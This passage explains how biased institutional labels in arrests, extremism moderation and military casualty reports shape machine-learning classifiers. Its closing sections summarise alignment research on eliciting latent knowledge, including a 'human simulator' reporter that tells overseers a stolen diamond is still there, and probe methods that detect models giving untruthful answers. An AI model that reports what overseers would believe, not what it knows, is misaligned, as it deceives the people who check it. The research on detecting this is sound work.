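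The study omits the many crimes that police did not know about. In a national survey for 2019, victims had reported about two in five violent crimes to police. Some agencies may also leave unsolved cases out of the data they submit, and some of the people arrested will have been innocent.

### Drugs and driving

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) cites estimates that Black people make up 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users in the United States but account for 29 per cent of drug arrests. The comparison is rough because it doesn't account for how often people use drugs, whether they sell them, or whether they do either in public.

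Better evidence comes from studies that measured offending separately. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Among people who delivered drugs, police arrested Black people at a higher rate than white people, because police concentrated their resources in particular places. Cai and colleagues used mobile phone movements to estimate how much speeding occurred in different neighbourhoods. After they accounted for this, the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods.

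These findings are compatible with those on violence. Police usually learn of an assault because somebody reports it, so the arrest rate depends on how many of these cases they solve. Most drug sales go unreported, so the number of arrests depends on where officers look. Police can patrol a Black neighbourhood heavily and still leave most assaults there unsolved.

Findings on violence also depend on the comparison. Lantz and Wenger found that incidents with Black offenders were less likely to end in arrest. But when they looked only at crimes that a Black and a white person had committed together, the Black partner was slightly more likely to be arrested. Because both partners took part in the same crime, this comparison is better evidence of how police treat individuals, though such pairs are not typical offenders.

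A label such as "any new arrest" combines all of these offences. Its errors may be in opposite directions for assault and drug possession, and its overall bias in a given county will depend on the local mix of offences.

### A county where the offending is simulated

A theorem by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues gives conditions under which an extra feature makes predictions of the true outcome worse. The researchers applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict rearrest. The simple model used age and the number of previous arrests, and the complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area.

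They had no record of who really reoffended, so they simulated it. Each person committed a new offence with this probability:

P(offence) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + (previous arrests)/2 + ρ × area)

Here "area" is 1 for a heavily policed area and 0 elsewhere, and logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability. The unknown ρ (rho) is the effect of the area on offending. For a 30-year-old with two previous arrests, the probability of offending is 43 per cent outside the heavily policed areas. Inside them, it is also 43 per cent if ρ is zero, but 55 per cent if ρ is 0.5.

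The researchers varied ρ and checked how well each model ranked people by simulated offending. As in their simplified example of policing and arrests, the simple model did better when the area had little effect on offending, and the complex model did better when the effect was strong enough.

The simulation shows how much a decision about features depends on an assumption about behaviour, but it cannot establish ρ for this county or anywhere else. The formula also takes its weights for age and previous arrests from a regression on real rearrests. It therefore assumes that an arrest record predicts offending about as well as it predicts arrest, and that each previous arrest means the same in both kinds of area. If police in one area make twice as many arrests for the same conduct, the second assumption is false.

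### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that when the tool flagged someone as likely to reoffend, it was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Police rearrested 63 per cent of the Black defendants it flagged and 59 per cent of the white ones. But among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those whom police rearrested, it had failed to flag 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants.

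Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool was unbiased because a flag meant about the same thing for both races. ProPublica answered that things looked very different to the defendants whom it wrongly classified as future criminals. Researchers later proved that a tool cannot generally satisfy both standards when the two groups have different rearrest rates. The reason is a formula that always holds:

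false positive rate = (1 − false negative rate) × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If police rearrest the same share of flagged people in two groups but a larger share of one group overall, the groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. ProPublica's figures imply that police rearrested about 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants.

Both of those rates were too high. Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that the journalists had kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had reoffended but dropped them if they had not. Correcting this mistake lowered the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent, but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica had based its main criticism.

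Both sides used rearrest as the outcome, so a "false positive" was a flagged person with no new arrest, even if that person had committed a crime without being caught. A "true positive" could be someone arrested for driving with an expired licence, which ProPublica's *Machine Bias* gives as an example of the offences it counted.

Using arrests to measure reoffending can distort a tool's error rates. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 reoffend in each of two groups, and police catch 50 of them in the first group and 35 in the second. A perfect tool would flag only the 60 who reoffend in each group. Measured against arrests, its false positive rate would be 20 per cent in the first group (10 of the 50 people not arrested) and 38 per cent in the second (25 of 65). An auditor would conclude that this tool was biased against the second group, which police watched less closely, even though it made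 no errors. The real COMPAS figures could overstate or understate the tool's bias in predicting crime, depending on which offences led to the arrests.

PATTERN doesn't fully meet even the standard that Northpointe defended. The National Institute of Justice found that, at the same score on the general scales, Black, Hispanic and Asian people were less likely than white people to be rearrested or returned to custody. The tool therefore overestimates their risk relative to white people's, even if arrest is the right outcome to predict.

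### A model trained on COMPAS scores

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested whether a standard model adds to the racial disparity in its training data. They divided 60,789 COMPAS scores collected by ProPublica into high and low risk, then trained a logistic regression, a simple and common kind of classifier, to predict the class. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as everyone else to be in the high-risk class in the training data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. By Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's measure, the model increased the disparity by 20.58 per cent.

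The paper presents this as evidence that models like COMPAS amplify the bias in arrest data. But the labels were COMPAS's own scores, not arrests. The result shows that a model trained to copy COMPAS exaggerated the disparity in COMPAS's classifications. It does not show whether COMPAS exaggerated a disparity in arrests.

The amplification may also have a simpler cause than biased data. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another have the label "high risk", and a model's only input is group membership. The model will give probabilities of 60 and 30 per cent, and a cut-off of 50 per cent will then put everyone in the first group in the high-risk class and nobody in the second. This would happen even if the labels were perfectly accurate. The size of the effect depends on the cut-off for "high risk", which the article gives as a score of six in the main text and five in an appendix.

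The authors also estimate that being Black raises a person's COMPAS score by 12 to 19 per cent, other things being equal. They write that they controlled for criminal history, but their table of variables, which lists age, sex, marital status and custody status, doesn't include the number of previous arrests. Without that count, some of the estimated effect of race could be due to differences in people's criminal records.

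The second half of the article is about how making the model fairer affects its accuracy. Adjusting the model so that it put Black people and others in the high-risk class at nearly the same rate reduced its accuracy from 76 to 52.5 per cent for Black people, and from 82 to 78 per cent for everyone else. The article argues that this is not a real loss to society, because the outcome the model predicted was itself racially biased.

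The article is right that accuracy in predicting a biased label is a poor measure of social cost. But nobody in the dispute has data on who committed crimes, so this doesn't show that the adjusted model is better at predicting crime. The article's counts also suggest that the rates are equal because the model gives almost everyone the same answer. In the comparison with follow-up data, it put about 98 per cent of each group in the same class, which makes it of little use to a judge.

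### The case for arrest data

Police departments routinely record arrests with dates and charges, so developers can obtain the same outcome measure for tens of thousands of people. The Department of Justice has defended PATTERN's definition partly on the grounds that the department lacked data on convictions and that other federal agencies used a similar definition, which made recidivism rates comparable. Within one city and for one kind of offence, arrests may also be a fair guide to who offends more. The arrest rates in Memphis and Nashville are a reason to distrust comparisons between cities. A city with enough data could train its own model, but most places don't have enough.

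Arrests also measure some offences much better than others. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, police make an arrest in about 70 per cent of murders, with only a small difference by race. But a developer who kept only well-measured offences would have too few examples. Of the 5,157 women in the PATTERN review, only 285 were arrested for any kind of violence within three years, and far fewer would have been arrested for murder.

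Another argument is that judges already rely on the same information. In Utah, they decided from files that included the police account of the arrest. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a tool with what officials would do without it, which for bail means the judge's discretion. They note that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67 per cent after the state adopted algorithmic assessments in 2017, but that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms. A biased score could still be better than a more biased judge. That is a reason to use the tool, but not to read its output as the probability of a crime. A judge can also see that an arrest was for an expired licence and disregard it, whereas a model trained on a yes-or-no label has to treat it as a failure like any other.

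Critics of PATTERN want a different label. In a statement included in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union asked the Department of Justice to count only convictions for new crimes. That would exclude arrests that did not lead to a conviction, but it would miss more real offences and make the label depend on prosecutors' decisions as well as policing. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a measure of reconviction. A year later the National Institute of Justice still did not know when the data would be available. The ACLU had also proposed the smaller change of not counting people who return to prison only for technical violations. It argued that the department should already have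 the data for that because the Bureau of Prisons takes these people back.

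## How content becomes labelled extremist

When a platform removes a post as extremist, the only event on record is its own decision, whereas police at least record an arrest that a risk score can try to predict. Usually, either the platform links the post to a name on a designation list (an official list of groups or people declared terrorist or extremist), or a moderator judges the post against a written policy. Either decision can become a label for training the next classifier.

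### A shared database of fingerprints

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit that helps technology companies find terrorist material. It began in 2017 with four members and had 39 by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic and TikTok joined in 2025, and X, a founding member, left.

GIFCT runs a database of hashes, which are numerical fingerprints of images, videos and documents. Nobody can reconstruct the original file from its hash. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also matches copies that look similar.

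Suppose a moderator at one company finds an Islamic State execution video. The company calculates the video's hash and, if the video meets GIFCT's criteria, adds the hash to the database with labels describing the content. When someone uploads a copy to another member's platform, that platform calculates the hash and finds the match. It doesn't remove the video automatically, but sends it to a human reviewer, who applies the second company's own policy.

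GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) sets out three ways for material to qualify:

- It is associated with a terrorist entity on the UN Security Council's sanctions list.
- The perpetrator or an accomplice created it, and the attack led GIFCT to activate its emergency procedure.
- It fits a set of "behavioral" criteria, which cover attackers' manifestos and branded terrorist publications, for example.

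Originally, content qualified for the hash database only if it came from a person or group on the UN sanctions list. GIFCT (2021) explained that the founding companies had chosen the list as common ground, and that nearly all the hashes were therefore of content from groups such as al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State. Three manifestos that circulated widely among white supremacists did not qualify, although many people regarded them as terrorist propaganda. GNET (2021), GIFCT's academic research network, added that the UN list could bias the database even if the list was fair, because states have to agree to sanction a person or group before it is listed. A classifier trained on such material would share SKYNET's weakness, because its positive examples would all be cases that institutions had already identified.

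The newer criteria reduce that bias but rely more on judgement. About 92 per cent of the 2.4 million hashes now have a behavioural label. Three-quarters of those labels are for "glorification of terrorist acts", and only 2 per cent are for imminent, credible threats. Reviewers can easily agree that a video carries Islamic State's logo, but they may disagree about whether a montage of a dead fighter glorifies or mourns him.

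Members can tell GIFCT whether they agree with a hash's labels. By the end of 2025 they had done so for about 2 per cent of the hashes, and they nearly always agreed. This agreement is weak evidence that the labels are valid, since the members chose which hashes to comment on and judged them by the same criteria used to label them.

A developer can't train a useful extremism classifier on the hashes alone, because they are designed to identify files without revealing their contents. The database affects training indirectly, by sending particular posts to reviewers whose decisions then become labels. Classifiers can also help decide what goes on a list. *Understanding hash list sizes*, by the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism, reports that the group has hashed 213,512 pieces of content for a separate list, using both manual and machine-learning classification.

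### Meta and the word "shaheed"

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also keeps its own list of "dangerous organizations and individuals". It designates those that "proclaim a violent mission or are engaged in violence", and restricts what users may say about them. Until 2024, Meta removed any post that used the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", for a designated person, because it treated any such use as praise. It told the Oversight Board, the body that reviews its moderation decisions, that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

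"Shaheed" has several meanings. Speakers of Arabic and many other languages use it for people who die in accidents, in natural disasters or while serving their country, and in some communities it is a personal name. A news report could call a designated person "shaheed" without approving of him. Meta allowed users to report on, condemn or neutrally discuss designated people, but not in posts that called them "shaheed". It acknowledged that it might be removing a significant amount of speech not intended as praise, particularly by Arabic speakers. It began a review in 2020 that ended without agreement, and in February 2023 it asked the Board for advice.

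In March 2024 the Board called the rule disproportionate and recommended ending it. It said Meta should remove a post that calls a designated person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains a signal of violence. The three signals are an image of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one (or a call for others to do so), and a reference to an attack that Meta has designated. The Board said news reports and neutral discussion should be exempt even in these cases.

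Meta had proposed six signals, including military language. It tested the Board's shorter list of three on real posts and, in July 2024, agreed to adopt it. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) reports that the three signals captured the most potentially harmful content, but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much harmful content the old rule caught that the new one would miss. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) had warned that the change would let more pro-terror content through, and urged Meta to spend more on enforcing its ban on glorifying violence.

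The old rule would also have affected Meta's classifiers, because Meta trains them on its reviewers' decisions. For each violation, the reviewer records which policy the post broke, and Meta uses these records to improve its algorithms and its lists of known violating content. It reassesses many of its classifiers for accuracy after each human review.

Suppose 1,000 posts call a designated person "shaheed", of which 300 praise him and 700 report his death or discuss it neutrally. A reviewer following the old rule would label all 1,000 as violations. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to flag any post that contains both the word and the name. An audit against the rule would find both the reviewer and the classifier 100 per cent accurate, although only 30 per cent of the posts contained praise.

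Meta chooses which posts to send to reviewers based on how severe the possible violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. If the classifier gives low scores to one kind of extremist post, reviewers may therefore rarely see those posts or correct their scores. Meta partly offsets this by choosing some content for review because its models perform badly on it.

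### When a designation changes

Governments sometimes add groups to their lists of designated organisations or remove them. This creates a natural experiment, because an old post's correct label under the list may change while its wording stays the same.

In July 2025 the United States revoked its designation of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) as a foreign terrorist organisation. The group had led the overthrow of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, seven months earlier. Its separate UN listing remained in place, so an HTS propaganda video could still qualify for GIFCT's database.

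The American decision also matters under Meta's worldwide rules. Under a policy announced in January 2024, Meta won't consider removing a group from its own list while the group is on any of three US government lists, two for terrorism and one for drug trafficking. The group must also have stopped engaging in violence or hate and no longer be a symbol of them. The revocation removed one obstacle for HTS but did not require Meta to delist it. Meta does not publish its list, so outsiders cannot tell from the American decision whether HTS is still on it.

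In an example of the opposite change, Britain proscribed the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation in July 2025. The High Court ruled against the government in February 2026, but in June five appeal judges found the ban lawful (The Jewish Chronicle, *Palestine Action proscription is lawful, Court of Appeal rules*, 2026). The Supreme Court heard a further appeal in November and reserved its judgment (The Jewish Chronicle, *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal*, 2026). Police have made thousands of arrests under the ban.

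Huda Ammori, the group's co-founder, argues that only 1 per cent of its activities could count as terrorism. Whether or not she is right, a designation applies to the whole organisation. If a platform labels every post that supports a designated group as a violation, praise of a peaceful march and praise of an attack get the same label in its classifier's training data.

A platform can delist a group immediately, but its classifier has already learned the old labels. Suppose the training data contains 9,000 posts praising HTS from before the platform delisted the group, all labelled as violations. The developer adds 1,000 similar posts from afterwards, labelled as acceptable, and retrains the model. If the model cannot tell the old posts from the new ones, it will give each a 90 per cent chance of being a violation. After a new ban, the same proportions of old and new posts would produce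 the opposite mistake, and the model would give posts supporting the banned group only a 10 per cent chance of being violations.

The developer has to relabel or remove the old examples, which is much easier if each label came with a date and the name of the designated group. A record only that a post broke the policy on dangerous organisations would not be enough. The post may also have been deleted. GIFCT notes that members delete content after a retention period and may then remove its hash from the database because they no longer have the original. A developer cannot relabel a deleted post, though a model trained on it may still be in use.

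The text of a post may not be enough to determine its label. The same message supporting Palestine Action could be lawful in another country but a crime in Britain, or lawful in June 2025 but criminal a month later. A classifier given only the text has to assign it the same score in every case.

Labels that matched the American list before the July 2025 revocation were still correct when reviewers applied them. But if the Supreme Court finds that Britain's ban was unlawful from the start, labels that followed it will have been based on a legal mistake, even if every reviewer applied the list correctly.

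To measure how far a classifier still follows an old list, a platform could run the unchanged model on posts from before the designation changed and have reviewers relabel those posts under the new list. Any new disagreement would be due to the changed rule, because the model and the posts would be the same. Comparing old posts with new ones would be less informative. After HTS took power, for example, people probably wrote more about its ministers and less about its battles, which alone could change the model's scores.

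### The 839 quotations

When no list settles what counts as "extremist", somebody has to define the term and apply the definition to each text. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) describes such a process in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. Lane, Holmes and colleagues worked at QinetiQ, a British defence company, with funding from the government's Defence and Security Accelerator. They wanted to track what people write online and alert analysts when someone seems likely to become involved in extremism or terrorism.

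The team took 839 quotations by 48 people from Wikiquote, the public quotation collection. The speakers were Islamist and far-right terrorists and extremists, Muslim campaigners against violence, and British and EU politicians, who stood in for the general population. Three team members independently sorted the quotations without knowing who had said them, and the team combined their ratings into one label per quotation.

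| Label | Definition given to the raters | Quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Centrist | "someone with moderate views" | 681 |
| Extremist | "someone with vocal opposition to fundamental values including democracy" | 130 |
| Terrorist | "criminal with an ideological motive, including willingness to kill or harm civilians" | 28 |

Hiding the speakers' names was sensible, since a rater who knew that a sentence came from Osama bin Laden might have judged the man instead of the sentence. But the definitions describe kinds of people, while the raters had only a quotation to judge. They also had to decide which values were fundamental. The definitions' wording is close to the British government's 2011 definition of extremism, which referred to "fundamental British values" and which the government replaced in 2024. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe extremist views as ones that "could incite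 violence". This is a different test, because someone who peacefully campaigns to replace parliament with an absolute monarch opposes democracy without inciting violence.

The researchers converted each quotation into 512 numbers that represent its meaning and trained a classifier on the labels. They tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, holding out each tenth of the data in turn. The classifier detected 97 per cent of the terrorist quotations and correctly rejected 95 per cent of the others. In a separate test without the terrorist quotations, it detected 81 per cent of the extremist ones. In a test with all three labels, it identified only 47 per cent of the extremist quotations and labelled another 43 per cent terrorist.

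Even the result for terrorism is weaker than it looks. If the model rejects 95 per cent of the other 811 quotations, it still raises about 41 false alarms alongside 27 correct detections, so only about four in ten alerts would be right. The paper's proportions correspond to 39 centrist speakers, four extremists and five terrorists, and nearly all the terrorist quotations came from those five. The cross-validation appears to have split the data by quotation rather than by speaker. If so, the model could do well by recognising the favourite subjects of people whose other quotations were in its training data.

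It could also rely on topic. The researchers found that British politics was typical of the centrist quotations and references to the "twin towers" were typical of the terrorist ones. Swear words and American politics were typical of the extremist category, partly because the dataset included right-wing American extremists. An American who swears about Congress may therefore resemble an extremist more than a British minister does, regardless of their views on democracy. Including Muslim campaigners against violence was a good safeguard against a similar mistake about Islam, but the dataset has no equivalent group of Americans who are angry but harmless.

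The choice of speakers affects predictions about people even more. In this dataset, a quotation labelled extremist has about a 58 per cent chance of coming from a terrorist, because about one speaker in ten is a terrorist. If one person in 10,000 were a terrorist and one in 100 an extremist, and each group talked as it does in the dataset, the chance would fall to about 0.5 per cent.

If analysts' judgements of the alerts were used as labels to train the next version, the system could reinforce its own mistakes, as a targeting system could. The paper does not propose such retraining, but it is ordinary practice elsewhere. Meta, for example, uses reviewers' decisions in this way.

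### Other definitions of extremism

Other researchers draw the boundary in different places. In *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues use "extremism" for ideologies that promote violence against an out-group. They collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynistic one. They also tested their models on Counter, a dataset in English, French and Arabic from *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024). Counter covers ideologies from jihadism to the far right and grades posts on six levels, from "neutral" to a call for action against others. In *Beyond the pale* (2026), Nikolaev and Mattheis used the current British definition and two academic ones, by Berger and Schmid.

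| Source | What counts as extremist or radical |
|---|---|
| Lane and colleagues | Vocal opposition to fundamental values, including democracy |
| de Kock and colleagues | An ideology that promotes violence against an out-group |
| Counter dataset | A radical perspective opposed to a political, social or religious system |
| British government | Promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy others' rights, replace liberal democracy, or help others do so |
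| Berger | A belief that the in-group's success always requires hostile action against an out-group |
| Schmid | Political expression outside the moderate mainstream, typically anti-democratic, intolerant and willing to use violence |

The peaceful monarchist is an extremist under the first definition and could be a radical under the third, but is not an extremist under the second. A supporter of elections who wants to expel an ethnic minority by force is plainly an extremist under the second and fifth definitions. Whether this person is also an extremist under the first is less clear, because that depends on which values besides democracy count as fundamental.

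Counter's six levels preserve distinctions that a yes-or-no label would lose, so a developer can choose a different cut-off. The release also includes information on where annotators disagreed, which lets a developer check whether the disputed posts have something in common. The 839 quotations have only one combined label each.

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated how much the definition matters when the texts stay the same. They took 200,000 random documents from Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models, and had several models search them using each definition. After a second model checked the results from one of these models, 150 documents remained under the British definition, 157 under Schmid's and 176 under Berger's. The British and Schmid sets shared 135 documents, while the British and Berger sets shared 128. The British and Schmid definitions therefore selected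 mostly the same documents despite their different wording.

Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the selected documents and judged ten of them extremist. Five of those were among the ten documents selected under the British definition, three were among the ten selected under Schmid's, and two were among the ten selected under Berger's. These samples are too small to rank the definitions. She also added another rule by looking for known extremist narratives, promotion of extremist figures or extremist conspiracy theories.

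None of the 30 contained jihadist narratives. The researchers suggest that this may be because platforms remove content using designation lists that focus largely on jihadist groups, although it may reflect which websites Dolma's compilers copied. If the first explanation is right, the lists affect even datasets whose creators never consult them, because platforms remove some kinds of extremist content before anyone can collect it.

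### Testing a detector on another dataset

Researchers can test whether a detector has learned something general by training it on one dataset and testing it on another. Most of the evidence comes from hate speech and other offensive language, which have more datasets than extremism does. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) describes a 2019 experiment by Swamy and colleagues with four datasets. Macro-averaged F1 fell by between 2 and 30 points when detectors were tested on a different dataset. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found, and the macro average gives each class equal weight.

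*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) found the same general pattern with newer language models. Models fine-tuned (trained further) on one dataset often did best on that dataset but lost much of their advantage on others.

Different definitions may explain only part of the fall. Bäumler and colleagues found that the same label often means different things in different hate speech datasets, but the datasets also differ in other ways. *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge* (2023) reviews research that attributes such falls to mismatched categories, different mixtures of explicit and implicit hate, and differences of topic. Some datasets also contain many posts by a few users, so a model can learn those users' habits, much as a model could learn the five terrorists' subjects in the Wikiquote data.

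A detector's score can fall sharply even if the only change is that extremist posts are rarer. Suppose a detector finds 80 per cent of extremist posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. In a dataset where 200 of 1,000 posts are extremist, it scores a macro-averaged F1 of about 88. If only 20 in 1,000 are extremist, it scores about 67. The definition, the topics and both error rates are the same, but the score falls because most of the flagged posts are now false alarms.

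Relabelling can separate the effect of definitions from the effect of the texts themselves. Suppose a detector trained on dataset A agrees with 90 per cent of A's labels and 65 per cent of those in dataset B. If annotators relabel B's texts using A's codebook and agreement rises to 80 per cent, then 15 of the 25 lost percentage points came from how B's annotators had labelled the texts, and the other ten came from the texts. This works only if the new annotators apply A's codebook as the original annotators did.

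Girón and colleagues' method offers an easier way to infer how a dataset defines hate speech. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group, dehumanises that group or merely quotes somebody else. A small decision tree then learns from the dataset's labels which combinations of answers count as hate speech. People can read and compare the trees to see whether datasets differ in requiring a protected target. The method was usually less accurate than fine-tuning on the original dataset, though the gap narrowed with larger models, and it held up better on other datasets. Its results still depend on what the language model classifies as dehumanising.

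De Kock and colleagues' experiments suggest that unfamiliar language also matters. They trained a model to predict missing words in unlabelled posts from Stormfront and Incels before training it on Counter. This raised its scores for detecting radical content by up to 5.2 points, and training on posts from an unrelated ideology helped too. The definition of radical content stayed the same, so it can't explain the gain, which probably came from the model learning how people write on extremist forums.

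### The case for lists

Because definitions vary so much, platforms have good reasons to prefer a government list of terrorist groups. GIFCT's *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists* describes such lists as a necessary part of complying with the law. A designation also gives a company clear grounds to act. After Canada listed the Proud Boys, a far-right group, in 2021, platforms could act more fully against content they might previously have regarded as "awful but lawful".

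A public list is predictable because users can look up a name before posting. It can also be easier to challenge than a research team's codebook. Palestine Action's co-founder could take the British government to court, but someone whose words three raters had labelled extremist would have no comparable remedy.

These advantages depend on whose list a platform uses. The United States designated Iran's Revolutionary Guard as a terrorist organisation in 2019, and Iran designated the American military the following year. In 2022 Russian courts banned Facebook and Instagram for "extremist activities". GIFCT advises companies to prefer lists with published criteria and to compare national lists with those of international bodies. It also warns that platforms cannot tell from a listed name why someone shared a post, since activists, academics and journalists share terrorist material for legitimate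 reasons.

Outsiders get few of these advantages from Meta's list because they cannot read it. SMEX, a digital rights group, notes that civil society organisations have asked Meta for years to publish it. The Oversight Board made a more modest request, that Meta regularly publish the number of names in each tier. Meta refused, arguing that the numbers would be misleading without the full list. It also declined to publish its classifiers' accuracy by language or region. The errors that the Board found in the "shaheed" rule mainly affected speakers of Arabic and of languages that borrow the word, so a single worldwide accuracy figure could easily hide them.

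## What language models absorb when trained on one institution's judgements

A language model learns several meanings of "militant" before a developer fine-tunes it on one institution's labels. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, in which armies, journalists, courts and relatives of the dead use "militant" and "extremist" in different ways. Fine-tuning then adds to or alters this existing concept, whereas a classifier that works from a person's age, sex and conduct starts training without any concept of a militant.

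### Three things the model could learn

Suppose an army fine-tunes a language model on short reports about people its strikes have killed. Each report ends with the army's label, and the army labels unidentified men as militants by default.

The model's concept of a militant might change, so that it applies the word to unidentified men wherever they appear. Or the model might keep its old concept and learn a separate rule, roughly "this army would call him a militant", which it uses only for this task. It might also take on the outlook of someone who would write such labels, including opinions on subjects the reports never mention.

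A held-out test can't distinguish these possibilities, because under each of them the model gives the same answers to new reports in the same format. Training rewards a score close to P(Y'|X), however the model arrives at it. The model's answers to other kinds of question would differ depending on which possibility is true.

| Question | Changed concept | Separate rule | Labeller's outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
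| A new report on an unidentified man, in the army's format | Militant | Militant | Militant |
| The same report, in a conversation that doesn't mention the army | Militant | Same answer as before fine-tuning | Probably militant |
| A question about prison sentences or immigration | Same answer as before | Same answer as before | Closer to the labeller's likely opinion |

A separate rule is the easiest to correct, because the developer may be able to recover the older concept by asking a different question or putting another definition in the prompt. Correcting a changed concept would probably require new training data. A change of outlook could cause harm in tasks where nobody would look for it, for example if an immigration office used the same model to summarise asylum claims. A single model could also show a combination of these effects.

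### The diamond in the vault

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, arrived at the idea of a separate rule in a different way. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge predicted footage, and the system chooses actions whose predicted footage they would approve of. Some of those actions may be too complicated for anyone to follow. They might replace the diamond with a convincing fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good.

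To predict that footage correctly, however, the predictor must somehow represent the fake or the tampering. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on cases that people understand well enough to be sure of the answer, and they hope it will also be right about harder ones.

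Two different reporters would fit that training data perfectly. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, and would report that the diamond has gone. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and would report that the diamond is there. The two agree whenever a person can tell what happened. Christiano and his co-authors were unsure which one training would produce.

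That is what happens when every label is correct. When the human labellers make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because it copies the mistake and the translator does not. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues warn that any systematic error could have this effect. An army's default rule produces systematic errors. In the invented record of 1,000 deaths, a perfect translator would be marked wrong 270 times under the army's labels, while a simulator that called every man a militant would be marked wrong only 30 times.

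The argument is set up as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who looks for a case where it fails. The builder suggests, for example, that someone should operate the vault, deliberately try to fool the other labellers, and then write the labels, since this person would know about tampering the others had missed. The breaker replies that the model might then learn to simulate a better-informed human, who would still miss any trick that no human could understand. This objection is weaker for drone strikes because the missing knowledge is seldom beyond human understanding; at El Buur, Luul's brother could have corrected the label.

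Christiano and colleagues also suggest ways to tolerate bad labels. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. For an army, this would mean leaving unidentified men unlabelled, much as New America put them in a separate "unknown" category. Developers could also recheck the few training examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. Like software that looks for labelling errors, this would catch occasional mistakes but not labels assigned by a default rule.

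The argument is limited by design to plain questions with definite answers, such as whether a man was carrying a weapon, and excludes borderline cases. It also concerns the worst case, so it shows that a model could learn to simulate its labellers, but not how often this happens.

A later proposal would use the separate rule instead of preventing it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each evaluator is, and then asking it in use to behave as though an ideal evaluator were judging it. A developer with one army's labels has only one evaluator, but adding labels from Airwars and a court, and marking each label with its source, might at least encourage the model to distinguish between the three.

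### Alice, Bob and the probes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of whether a model can learn someone's errors while still representing the truth. They wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and gave each question two labels, a correct one and one produced by a faulty rule. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow the faulty rule when the name was "Bob". They fine-tuned eight language models on each question set, producing 96 fine-tuned models.

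Some of Bob's rules look a lot like an institution's shortcuts. He says a city has more than 30,000 people if it is in one of the ten most populous countries. He says a review is positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

The researchers then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's, to see whether the probes would recover the correct answer while the model was giving the wrong one. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

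In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method recovered about 75 per cent of the gap between those two probes, and 89 per cent when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

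Another method only tried to detect untrustworthy answers from the model. It recorded the usual pattern of probe scores across the model's layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts that deviated from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

These models had clearly learned a separate rule for Bob without losing the correct answers. But the training made that easy, because it also taught them the correct answers and put a name in every prompt to indicate which rule applied. An army's dataset contains only the army's labels, so training on it does less to keep a model's old concept intact, and the experiment doesn't show whether that concept would survive.

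### What a probe measures

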